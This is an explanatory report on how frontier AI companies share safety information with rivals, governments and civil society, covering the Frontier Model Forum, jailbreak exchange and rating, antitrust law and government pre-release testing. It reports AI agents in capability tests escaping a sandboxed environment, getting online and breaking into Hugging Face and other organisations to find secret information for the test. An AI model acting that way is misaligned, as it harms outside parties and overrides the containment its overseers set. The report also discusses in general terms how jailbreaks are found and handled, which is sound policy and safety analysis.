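# How AI Companies Share Safety Information with Governments, Researchers and Civil Society

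## What is shared, who takes part and how it began

Information sharing in AI safety is the exchange of knowledge that helps people prevent or limit the harm an AI system can do. Examples include a record of how scammers used a chatbot, a test result showing that a model can break into computer systems, or a way to bypass a model's safeguards. A handful of companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, hold much of this knowledge. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can currently do. Since 2023 these developers have set up channels to share some of what they know with one another, governments, academics and civil society, which includes charities, consumer groups, campaign groups and other organisations outside government and business. Most of the channels are voluntary, and several changed in the last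 months of 2026.

### Two very different risks

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts that used ChatGPT to help run influence campaigns. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators wrote in internal reports that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. ChatGPT played a modest part, as the operators used it mostly to write up their work for their superiors.

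Catching such campaigns is a job for trust and safety, the industry's name for preventing harm from the use and misuse of a service. The term is older than chatbots, and social networks have had trust and safety teams for years. It covers fraud, child abuse material, influence campaigns and help with weapons.

Concerns about weapons can arise from a company's own tests, before any known misuse. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections around its most advanced model because, after testing, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who were trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had worrying test results but no campaign to trace or victim to warn, and it called the decision precautionary.

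Developers therefore handle these findings differently. Once a developer has blocked an influence campaign, it can publish the names of the fake institutes and fake journalists, which are useful to editors and schools. But a detailed account of which questions about pathogens a model answers well could help the people the tests are meant to stop.

### What each party knows and lacks

Developers can see how people use their models. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed longer articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the company could connect the comments to the articles only because it saw how the operators were using its AI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). People outside a company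 cannot see this usage, examine models it has not released, or see the results of tests it has not shared.

However, a developer generally can't see what happens to text after it leaves the chatbot. The Russian operators of October 2026 also claimed to have spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims, and it caught them asking its models to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. In October 2024 OpenAI had based its rating of a different campaign's reach largely on the campaign's apparent partnerships with UK-based websites. The company later acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that independent researchers and VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had shown that the partnerships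 were probably fictional. Sometimes a single organisation can supply the missing fact. IBI, which featured in another operation that OpenAI exposed, listed UNICEF as a partner institution, but UNICEF denied it, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. IBI disputes the reporting about it but has not addressed UNICEF's denial.

Governments have intelligence services and can compel answers, but to find out what an unreleased model can do, they usually depend on the developer to give them access.

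Academics bring methods and independence. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told WXXI News that the Russian campaign fitted a long-standing pattern, and that the operators' attempt to save themselves work with AI had helped get them caught. Academics have much less information to work with on weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' published reports on their chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports gave few examples of the test material and little detail about the conditions under which testers elicited the model's answers. The research group Epoch AI is harsher, arguing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that outsiders know very little about the quality of most such tests. Epoch accepts that companies may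 be withholding details to avoid spreading dangerous information, but doubts that this is the only reason.

Civil society groups are closest to the people who get hurt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. OpenAI can read those messages in its records, but it has no comparable record of who paid, how much they lost or what happened to them afterwards. A person who has lost savings is more likely to turn to a bank, a charity or the police than to the company whose model wrote the message. Civil society groups see the damage but usually can't tell which model, if any, contributed to it.

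### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which leading developers exchange safety information, tried to distinguish them in a brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief compares them along four dimensions.

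| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
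| Participants | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing is usually voluntary and based on trust. Reporting is usually required by a law or an order, although a company may also report voluntarily. The table above follows the FMF's own table, which omits civil society, although the FMF's text includes it among those who share information.

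The most contestable part of the scheme is its treatment of near misses and other early signs of trouble, which the FMF calls precursor events. The FMF wants companies to share these voluntarily rather than under mandatory reporting rules. It argues that if the rules are too broad, authorities will get more trivial reports than they can handle, and companies will tell one another less for fear of triggering a legal duty. The argument has some merit, and the FMF points to aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems. But the FMF depends on fees from the companies that would have to do the reporting, and its scheme lets those companies decide what anyone else hears about a near miss.

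An incident in summer 2026 involved all of this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had lowered the usual guardrails and was running the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. As Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models exploited a flaw in another vendor's software, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information they could use in the test.

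Hugging Face detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update that by 29 July it was also working with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

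On 21 July, OpenAI published preliminary findings, which it said would help defenders understand what had happened. This prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Within nine days, it had found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*. One company's disclosure had thus exposed failures at a rival that neither the rival nor the three affected organisations had noticed.

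The July disclosure could have come sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and those on call decided that the test could continue. The alert is the kind of precursor event that the FMF would leave to voluntary channels. Anthropic began its own search only after the July disclosure.

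Incident reporting is the least clear part. Under SB 53, a California law of September 2025, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed such a report over the Hugging Face breach. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the higher figure is not a count of successful attacks. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge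 that every major AI lab has identified.

If the numbers are accurate, they are a strong argument against leaving governments to rely on what companies volunteer. They also illustrate the FMF's worry, since a company that expects its answers to appear in a complaint has a reason to give shorter ones.

### The White House commitments

The present arrangements go back to 21 July 2023, when President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments, public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight of them:

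1. red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully;
2. information sharing among companies and governments;
3. protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. rewards for outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated;
6. public reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
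7. research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. AI for large public problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the second commitment, the companies promised to work toward sharing information about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", and to establish or join a forum for doing so. The White House did not define trust and safety risks. In the seventh commitment, though, the companies promised in a single sentence to empower trust and safety teams, protect children and advance privacy, so the phrase seems to cover everyday harms as well as weapons. At the end of the second commitment, the companies said they would engage closely with civil society and academia "as appropriate".

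*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists the later signatories as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. From September, they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model. This was a sensible change, since several of the new signatories had models much less capable than the leading ones.

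AP reported on the day of the first announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, 2023). Wang and colleagues, who later scored all sixteen signatories, found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

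### The Frontier Model Forum, then and now

Five days later, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the forum that the companies had promised, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* lists the founders' four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, and to collaborate with "policymakers, academics, civil society and companies to share knowledge about trust and safety risks". The last objective repeats the White House's phrase "trust and safety risks" and includes civil society on the same footing as the other groups.

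As of late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes three mandates, which no longer include work on problems such as climate change. One is still to share information among government, academia, civil society and industry, but the subject is now "frontier AI safety and security". The FMF says it focuses primarily on significant risks to public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. A company qualifies for membership if its model outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by some months and still belong.

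The Frontier Model Forum's published work fits this description. Of the 18 issue briefs in its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, six have biology or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) in the title, and none mentions fraud, elections or children. Titles are a crude measure, but a more recent publication has a similar focus. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for comment until 21 December 2026, sets out a method for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so it would not apply to one that produces better scam letters.

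The agreement under which FMF members have shared information since March 2025 draws the same line. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the information must concern flaws in models (jailbreaks, for example), threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, or capabilities of concern, which are those that could cause large-scale harm. On a plain reading, the Peruvian school episode falls outside all three categories. The operators do not appear to have broken any safeguard or stolen any model, and writing reports for a superior is not a capability of concern.

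The FMF defends the narrow scope by arguing that a short, well-defined list brings together engineers who work on the same problem and gives them information they can use, whereas a vague mandate gives them too much irrelevant information. It also says it chose risks that existing channels, designed for AI more generally, handle badly. This is a reasonable defence of an exchange between engineers at rival companies, but it fits the 2023 mandate less well. The founders had promised to share knowledge about trust and safety risks with civil society, and the FMF says the pilot has so far run among its member companies. For the future, it mentions other frontier developers, government partners and the distribution of safety tools. The scope has not been narrow in every respect, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the FMF to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their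 models by training on the outputs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies regard this copying as a security risk because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens their revenue.

Fraud, influence campaigns, child abuse material, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not CBRN or advanced cyber threats, so information about them has to go through other channels. Developers share it mainly through their own public reports and direct arrangements with authorities, other companies and civil society groups. For the October 2026 campaigns, OpenAI published a report and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, shared information about both operations with "relevant authorities". It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

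## How rival developers share information with one another

The main private channel between rival developers is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025, which lets them exchange findings in confidence. Before that, the FMF had tried out briefings on material its members had already published. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, these briefings covered OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had made public, and the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies.

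### What the agreement covers

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed the information-sharing agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The FMF's public descriptions of the agreement include no requirement that a member share any particular finding.

The three categories of information (flaws, threats and capabilities of concern) are a little wider than their names suggest. Flaws include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats include the identities of possible attackers and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern include help with weapons and hacking, as well as "model autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction.

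The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve systems that spot attacks, and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe model development | Close known safety gaps, for example by training on artificially generated examples |
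| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
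| Vulnerability assessment | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Several of these arrangements overlap, but more importantly, they all restrict how a company may use what it learns. For example, a company that learns that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws may use this information to prepare its own tests and defences, but not to decide when to launch a competing product. This rule is hard to police because the same company builds both the defences and the product.

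The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it has said little about how. Felstead (2025) remarked in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of the mechanism were public. The FMF's later updates do not explain who would notice a breach of the rules or what would happen to the company responsible.

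### How a jailbreak could travel from one company to another

The FMF's updates do not describe how any single jailbreak was handled from its discovery at one company to a fix at another, but the terms of the agreement suggest how a case would probably proceed.

Suppose a red-teamer at one developer finds a way to make the company's model help with hacking. Colleagues would first check that the method works repeatedly, because a model's answers vary and a single success may be luck. They would assess how much the model helps once its safeguards are bypassed, and start on their own fix. Because jailbreaks count as flaws under the agreement, they could then send the prompts and their notes to other members through the FMF's confidential channel.

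A second developer would try the prompts on its own models, as the agreement permits. Some prompts would fail, because companies build their safeguards differently. If others worked, the agreement would also allow the developer to train its model to refuse such requests, adjust the software that screens questions and answers, and add the prompts to the tests it runs before each release so that the flaw does not return.

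The best argument for keeping the exchange private is that, until the second developer fixes the flaw, the prompts work against a product the public is using. But privacy also means that a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum may have the same flaw and not hear about it.

The second developer also has to decide how urgent the repair is, and the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) draft rating framework is meant to help. The FMF argues that without a common method, companies may judge the same jailbreak differently and work on minor ones before serious ones. Senior staff from every member except Meta endorsed the framework in the announcement. But the FMF still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger. Until then, the ratings are best treated as a shared vocabulary for discussing jailbreaks.

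### What the FMF says it has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May it called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member firms.

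These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them. Neither update says how many jailbreaks or warnings were shared, which companies supplied them, how many repairs followed or how long these took, and neither mentions an outside review. The contents of the exchange have to stay secret, but a yearly count of reports or an average repair time would not help an attacker. Such figures would also show whether all six companies contribute. Some members might be tempted to benefit from others' reports without contributing their own, because reporting a flaw means admitting a weakness to competitors.

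The Hugging Face breach of summer 2026 is a rough test of the channel. Agents that break out of a test environment would seem to fall under model autonomy, yet Anthropic began its own search only after OpenAI went public, 24 days after OpenAI's first internal alert. Either no warning passed through the channel in that time, or one did and it did not prompt a search. This is not necessarily the FMF's failure, since OpenAI's own staff had not seen the alert as a reason to stop the test and could not warn others of a danger they had not recognised.

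The FMF plans to extend the exchange to other developers and to governments, but its plans do not specify which ones or when. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 had called for a new centre for sharing and analysing information. Building on a working exchange is probably quicker, as Meserole argued, but it would leave the FMF and its six members at the centre of the system.

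### Sharing information about distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to combat distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. The Hindustan Times reported that by April 2026 the companies were trying to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service, identify who was behind them and block them. OpenAI confirmed its participation. Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment.

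Meserole extended the safety argument in June, warning that a foreign government could use the copied abilities against the United States. Meserole also warned that if the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it without safeguards, and no company can cut off their access. The second concern has some basis, because most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run.

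A person familiar with US officials' findings told reporters that unauthorised distillation cost Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in profit each year. The companies permit some outside developers to distil their models, provided the result does not compete with them. This condition suggests a partly commercial motive, because a rule designed purely for safety would depend on whether the copy had adequate safeguards.

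The safety argument is also weaker than it seems. People can strip the safeguards from an openly released model regardless of how its developer trained it, so the danger comes from the open release of capable models. Distillation matters because it may bring that release forward, but it is unclear by how much. As of April, the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

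Sharing of this kind therefore serves both interests, though the commercial one is easier to demonstrate. It can still fit the agreement, which covers unauthorised access to models. Technical signs that an account is harvesting answers in bulk resemble the information that security teams in many industries exchange. Estimates of lost customers, or plans to respond by cutting prices, would not be security information. The companies seem aware of the difference, since people familiar with the exchange said uncertainty about competition law was limiting what they shared.

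### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published reports on the results, which made the exercise much more open than the FMF's exchange. It also addressed a weakness of self-testing, since a company's tests tend to look for problems its staff have already thought of.

The companies tested only models that were already released, which Felstead identifies as the main limitation. A rival's test could lead to a repair but could not affect the decision to release the model.

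The two companies later discussed a more formal agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* places the talks before the security incidents of summer 2026. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes the proposed contract as legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the interface that business customers use, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The contract would again have excluded unreleased models.

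Accounts of what happened next conflict. Ehsan's investment column *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on another outlet's summary. A month later, the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), dated 27 October, described the negotiations as continuing. None of these accounts describes a signed agreement.

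Ehsan suggests that such a deal might fail because a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals where its safeguards break, and the rival could train its own model on the answers (distillation). If the company then releases the model despite a warning from the rival, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release, acknowledged that the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

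The worry about secrets seems overstated for the deal OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, since paying customers can already query the models it covered. The worry about liability is more serious, because a written warning makes it harder for a company to claim it did not know about a problem, but it is an odd reason for the public to accept less testing. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because a company that stays out avoids the paper trail, and that requiring every company to take part would remove this advantage. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other and keeping smaller ones out, without making anyone much safer.

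### What competition law allows

US competition law, usually called antitrust law, treats agreements between rivals with suspicion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves (*per se*), whatever the motive. These are typically agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

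The table gives Felstead's view of how the law would probably treat various kinds of cooperation on safety.

| What rival developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports or test each other's models | Unlikely to raise serious concern; a court would probably weigh benefits against harms |
| Share release dates, pricing plans or customer data | Risky even without a formal agreement, because it helps rivals coordinate |
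| Agree to pause development when a model fails a safety test | Considerable risk that a court treats it as a restriction of output |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Probably illegal, even if the money pays for safety research |
| Agree that one company serves businesses and the other consumers | Probably illegal |
| Pause independently, or because a law requires it | Little or no risk, as the rivals have made no agreement |

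The same piece of work can fall into more than one row. Two companies that test each other's released models run fairly little risk, but access to an unreleased model might let a rival guess when it will go on sale.

Agreements to pause work are the hardest to defend under antitrust law. Felstead examines an earlier proposal in which developers would hire a common auditor and all stop certain work if any company's model failed a test. One company's failure would then hold back its competitors' products, which looks like a restriction of output. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the companies' argument for the rule of reason but wouldn't guarantee that they win.

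Felstead does not think ordinary safety cooperation is illegal, but companies can't be sure, and a mistake is expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies have less official guidance than before.

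Felstead discusses several remedies:

- Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It already guarantees that courts will judge registered joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses.
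- Congress could exempt exchanges about the risks of frontier models, as it has done for cyber threats. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would cover information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. It would still let the authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines or a joint statement. This would be quicker than legislation, but it would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change course.
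- Companies could describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. This needs no new law or policy.

The exemption for exchanges best fits the FMF's work because it protects passing on a warning without protecting deals over products or prices. But the case for it is easy to overstate, since six large companies, all with good lawyers, have shared jailbreaks under existing law since March 2025. The reported hesitation is about distillation, where the information is closest to the companies' commercial interests. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on distillation in particular, and on export controls, which can also restrict what companies share.

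### The dispute over a waiver

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. According to Fladgate, he also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, Claims Journal reported on 15 September in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane gave no details of the work and said that an antitrust waiver was unnecessary, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom. Lawyers quoted in the debate warned that coordination among the largest developers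 could count as a restriction of output.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation. He said this could look like "moat digging", or building defences against competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, similarly argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

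Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Felstead's analysis suggests that the three companies can probably compare test methods and agree on how to report incidents without a waiver. Slowing down together would mean agreeing to limit what they produce, which would require either a waiver or a law that made the slowdown compulsory. Lehane has not said what the work involves, so it is impossible to tell which kind of cooperation it is.

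Ferguson's objection is strongest against a joint slowdown, which would keep today's market leaders ahead, and weaker against an exemption limited to sharing information. A small developer loses little if OpenAI tells Anthropic about a jailbreak, and would benefit from receiving the warning too. Requiring exempted exchanges to be open to any developer that can keep the material secure would partly address both Ferguson's concern and Gomez's.

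### The law on sharing cyber threats

Felstead wants to copy the precedent set by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may be about to expire. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, for security purposes. It also gives them some protection from liability. The Act would cover technical traces of an attempt to steal a model, but not test results about biological weapons, which AI developers also need to share.

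Congress set the law to lapse on 30 September 2025 but has since extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew it through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the procedures for sharing. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support.

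The obstacle is the Senate, where a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the cyber law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He said that senators were still negotiating and that a text might appear over the weekend, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

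As of 5 December 2026, the law was due to expire in six days and had not been renewed. If it lapses, companies will lose the explicit exemption for sharing information about cyber threats and go back to relying on the rule of reason, but such sharing will not become illegal.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a body that would set common safety standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

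The companies had first wanted federal involvement. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

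According to 李, the authority's four main tasks would be to support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should fulfil their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

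Membership was undecided too. The authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, though these companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, but the group had not yet formally approached everyone on its list.

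The proposed authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel the firms it oversees. But the AI companies have not said what powers their authority would have over a member that ignored its standards, or what would happen to a developer that declined to join.

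Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea that the industry could police itself. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models with no say in its standards. A person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November that the state instead set the baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

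The companies can answer some of this criticism. They first asked for federal oversight, and the White House told them to agree among themselves. Lehane argued that working together helps developers put safety first while they compete to build stronger models. OpenAI also reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, so it does not appear to be offering the authority as a substitute for law. Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if the authority could not enforce them, because each company now decides for itself what counts as an incident.

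None of this addresses the complaint about who writes the standards. The three companies could address much of it by giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on the governing board and by publishing their own models' test results first, but the reported plans include neither step. As of early December 2026, the companies did not appear to have launched the authority. Its value depends on its membership rules and enforcement powers, which were still unknown.

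## How developers give governments access to models and findings

Government testers often get access to models before release. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examines models that the public cannot yet use, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market.

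In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Many people still use the old abbreviation.

### One test, step by step

Testing starts with an agreement that a company is free to refuse. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By 24 June, Meta had still not signed, and the White House was urging it to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

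The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can find out what the model is capable of. If a model refuses to plan an attack on a computer network, testers learn only that its safeguards held on that occasion. They still do not know whether the model could plan the attack if somebody later found a jailbreak.

CAISI runs the tests, and specialists from other agencies can take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, presumably so that testers can use secret material that company staff may not see. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May agreements by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations,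 including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests of released models, so the number of pre-release tests is probably lower.

The findings go back to the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements". The developer can still release the model if it disagrees with a finding or is in a hurry.

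The last step, telling the public, often does not happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI nevertheless published reports on how safely certain systems performed, but later stopped, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. CAISI had not resumed publishing them by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

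The public may learn little about a government review of an AI model. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". His statement was voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the company nor the administration had to publish the results or even acknowledge the review.

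### A result the British institute published

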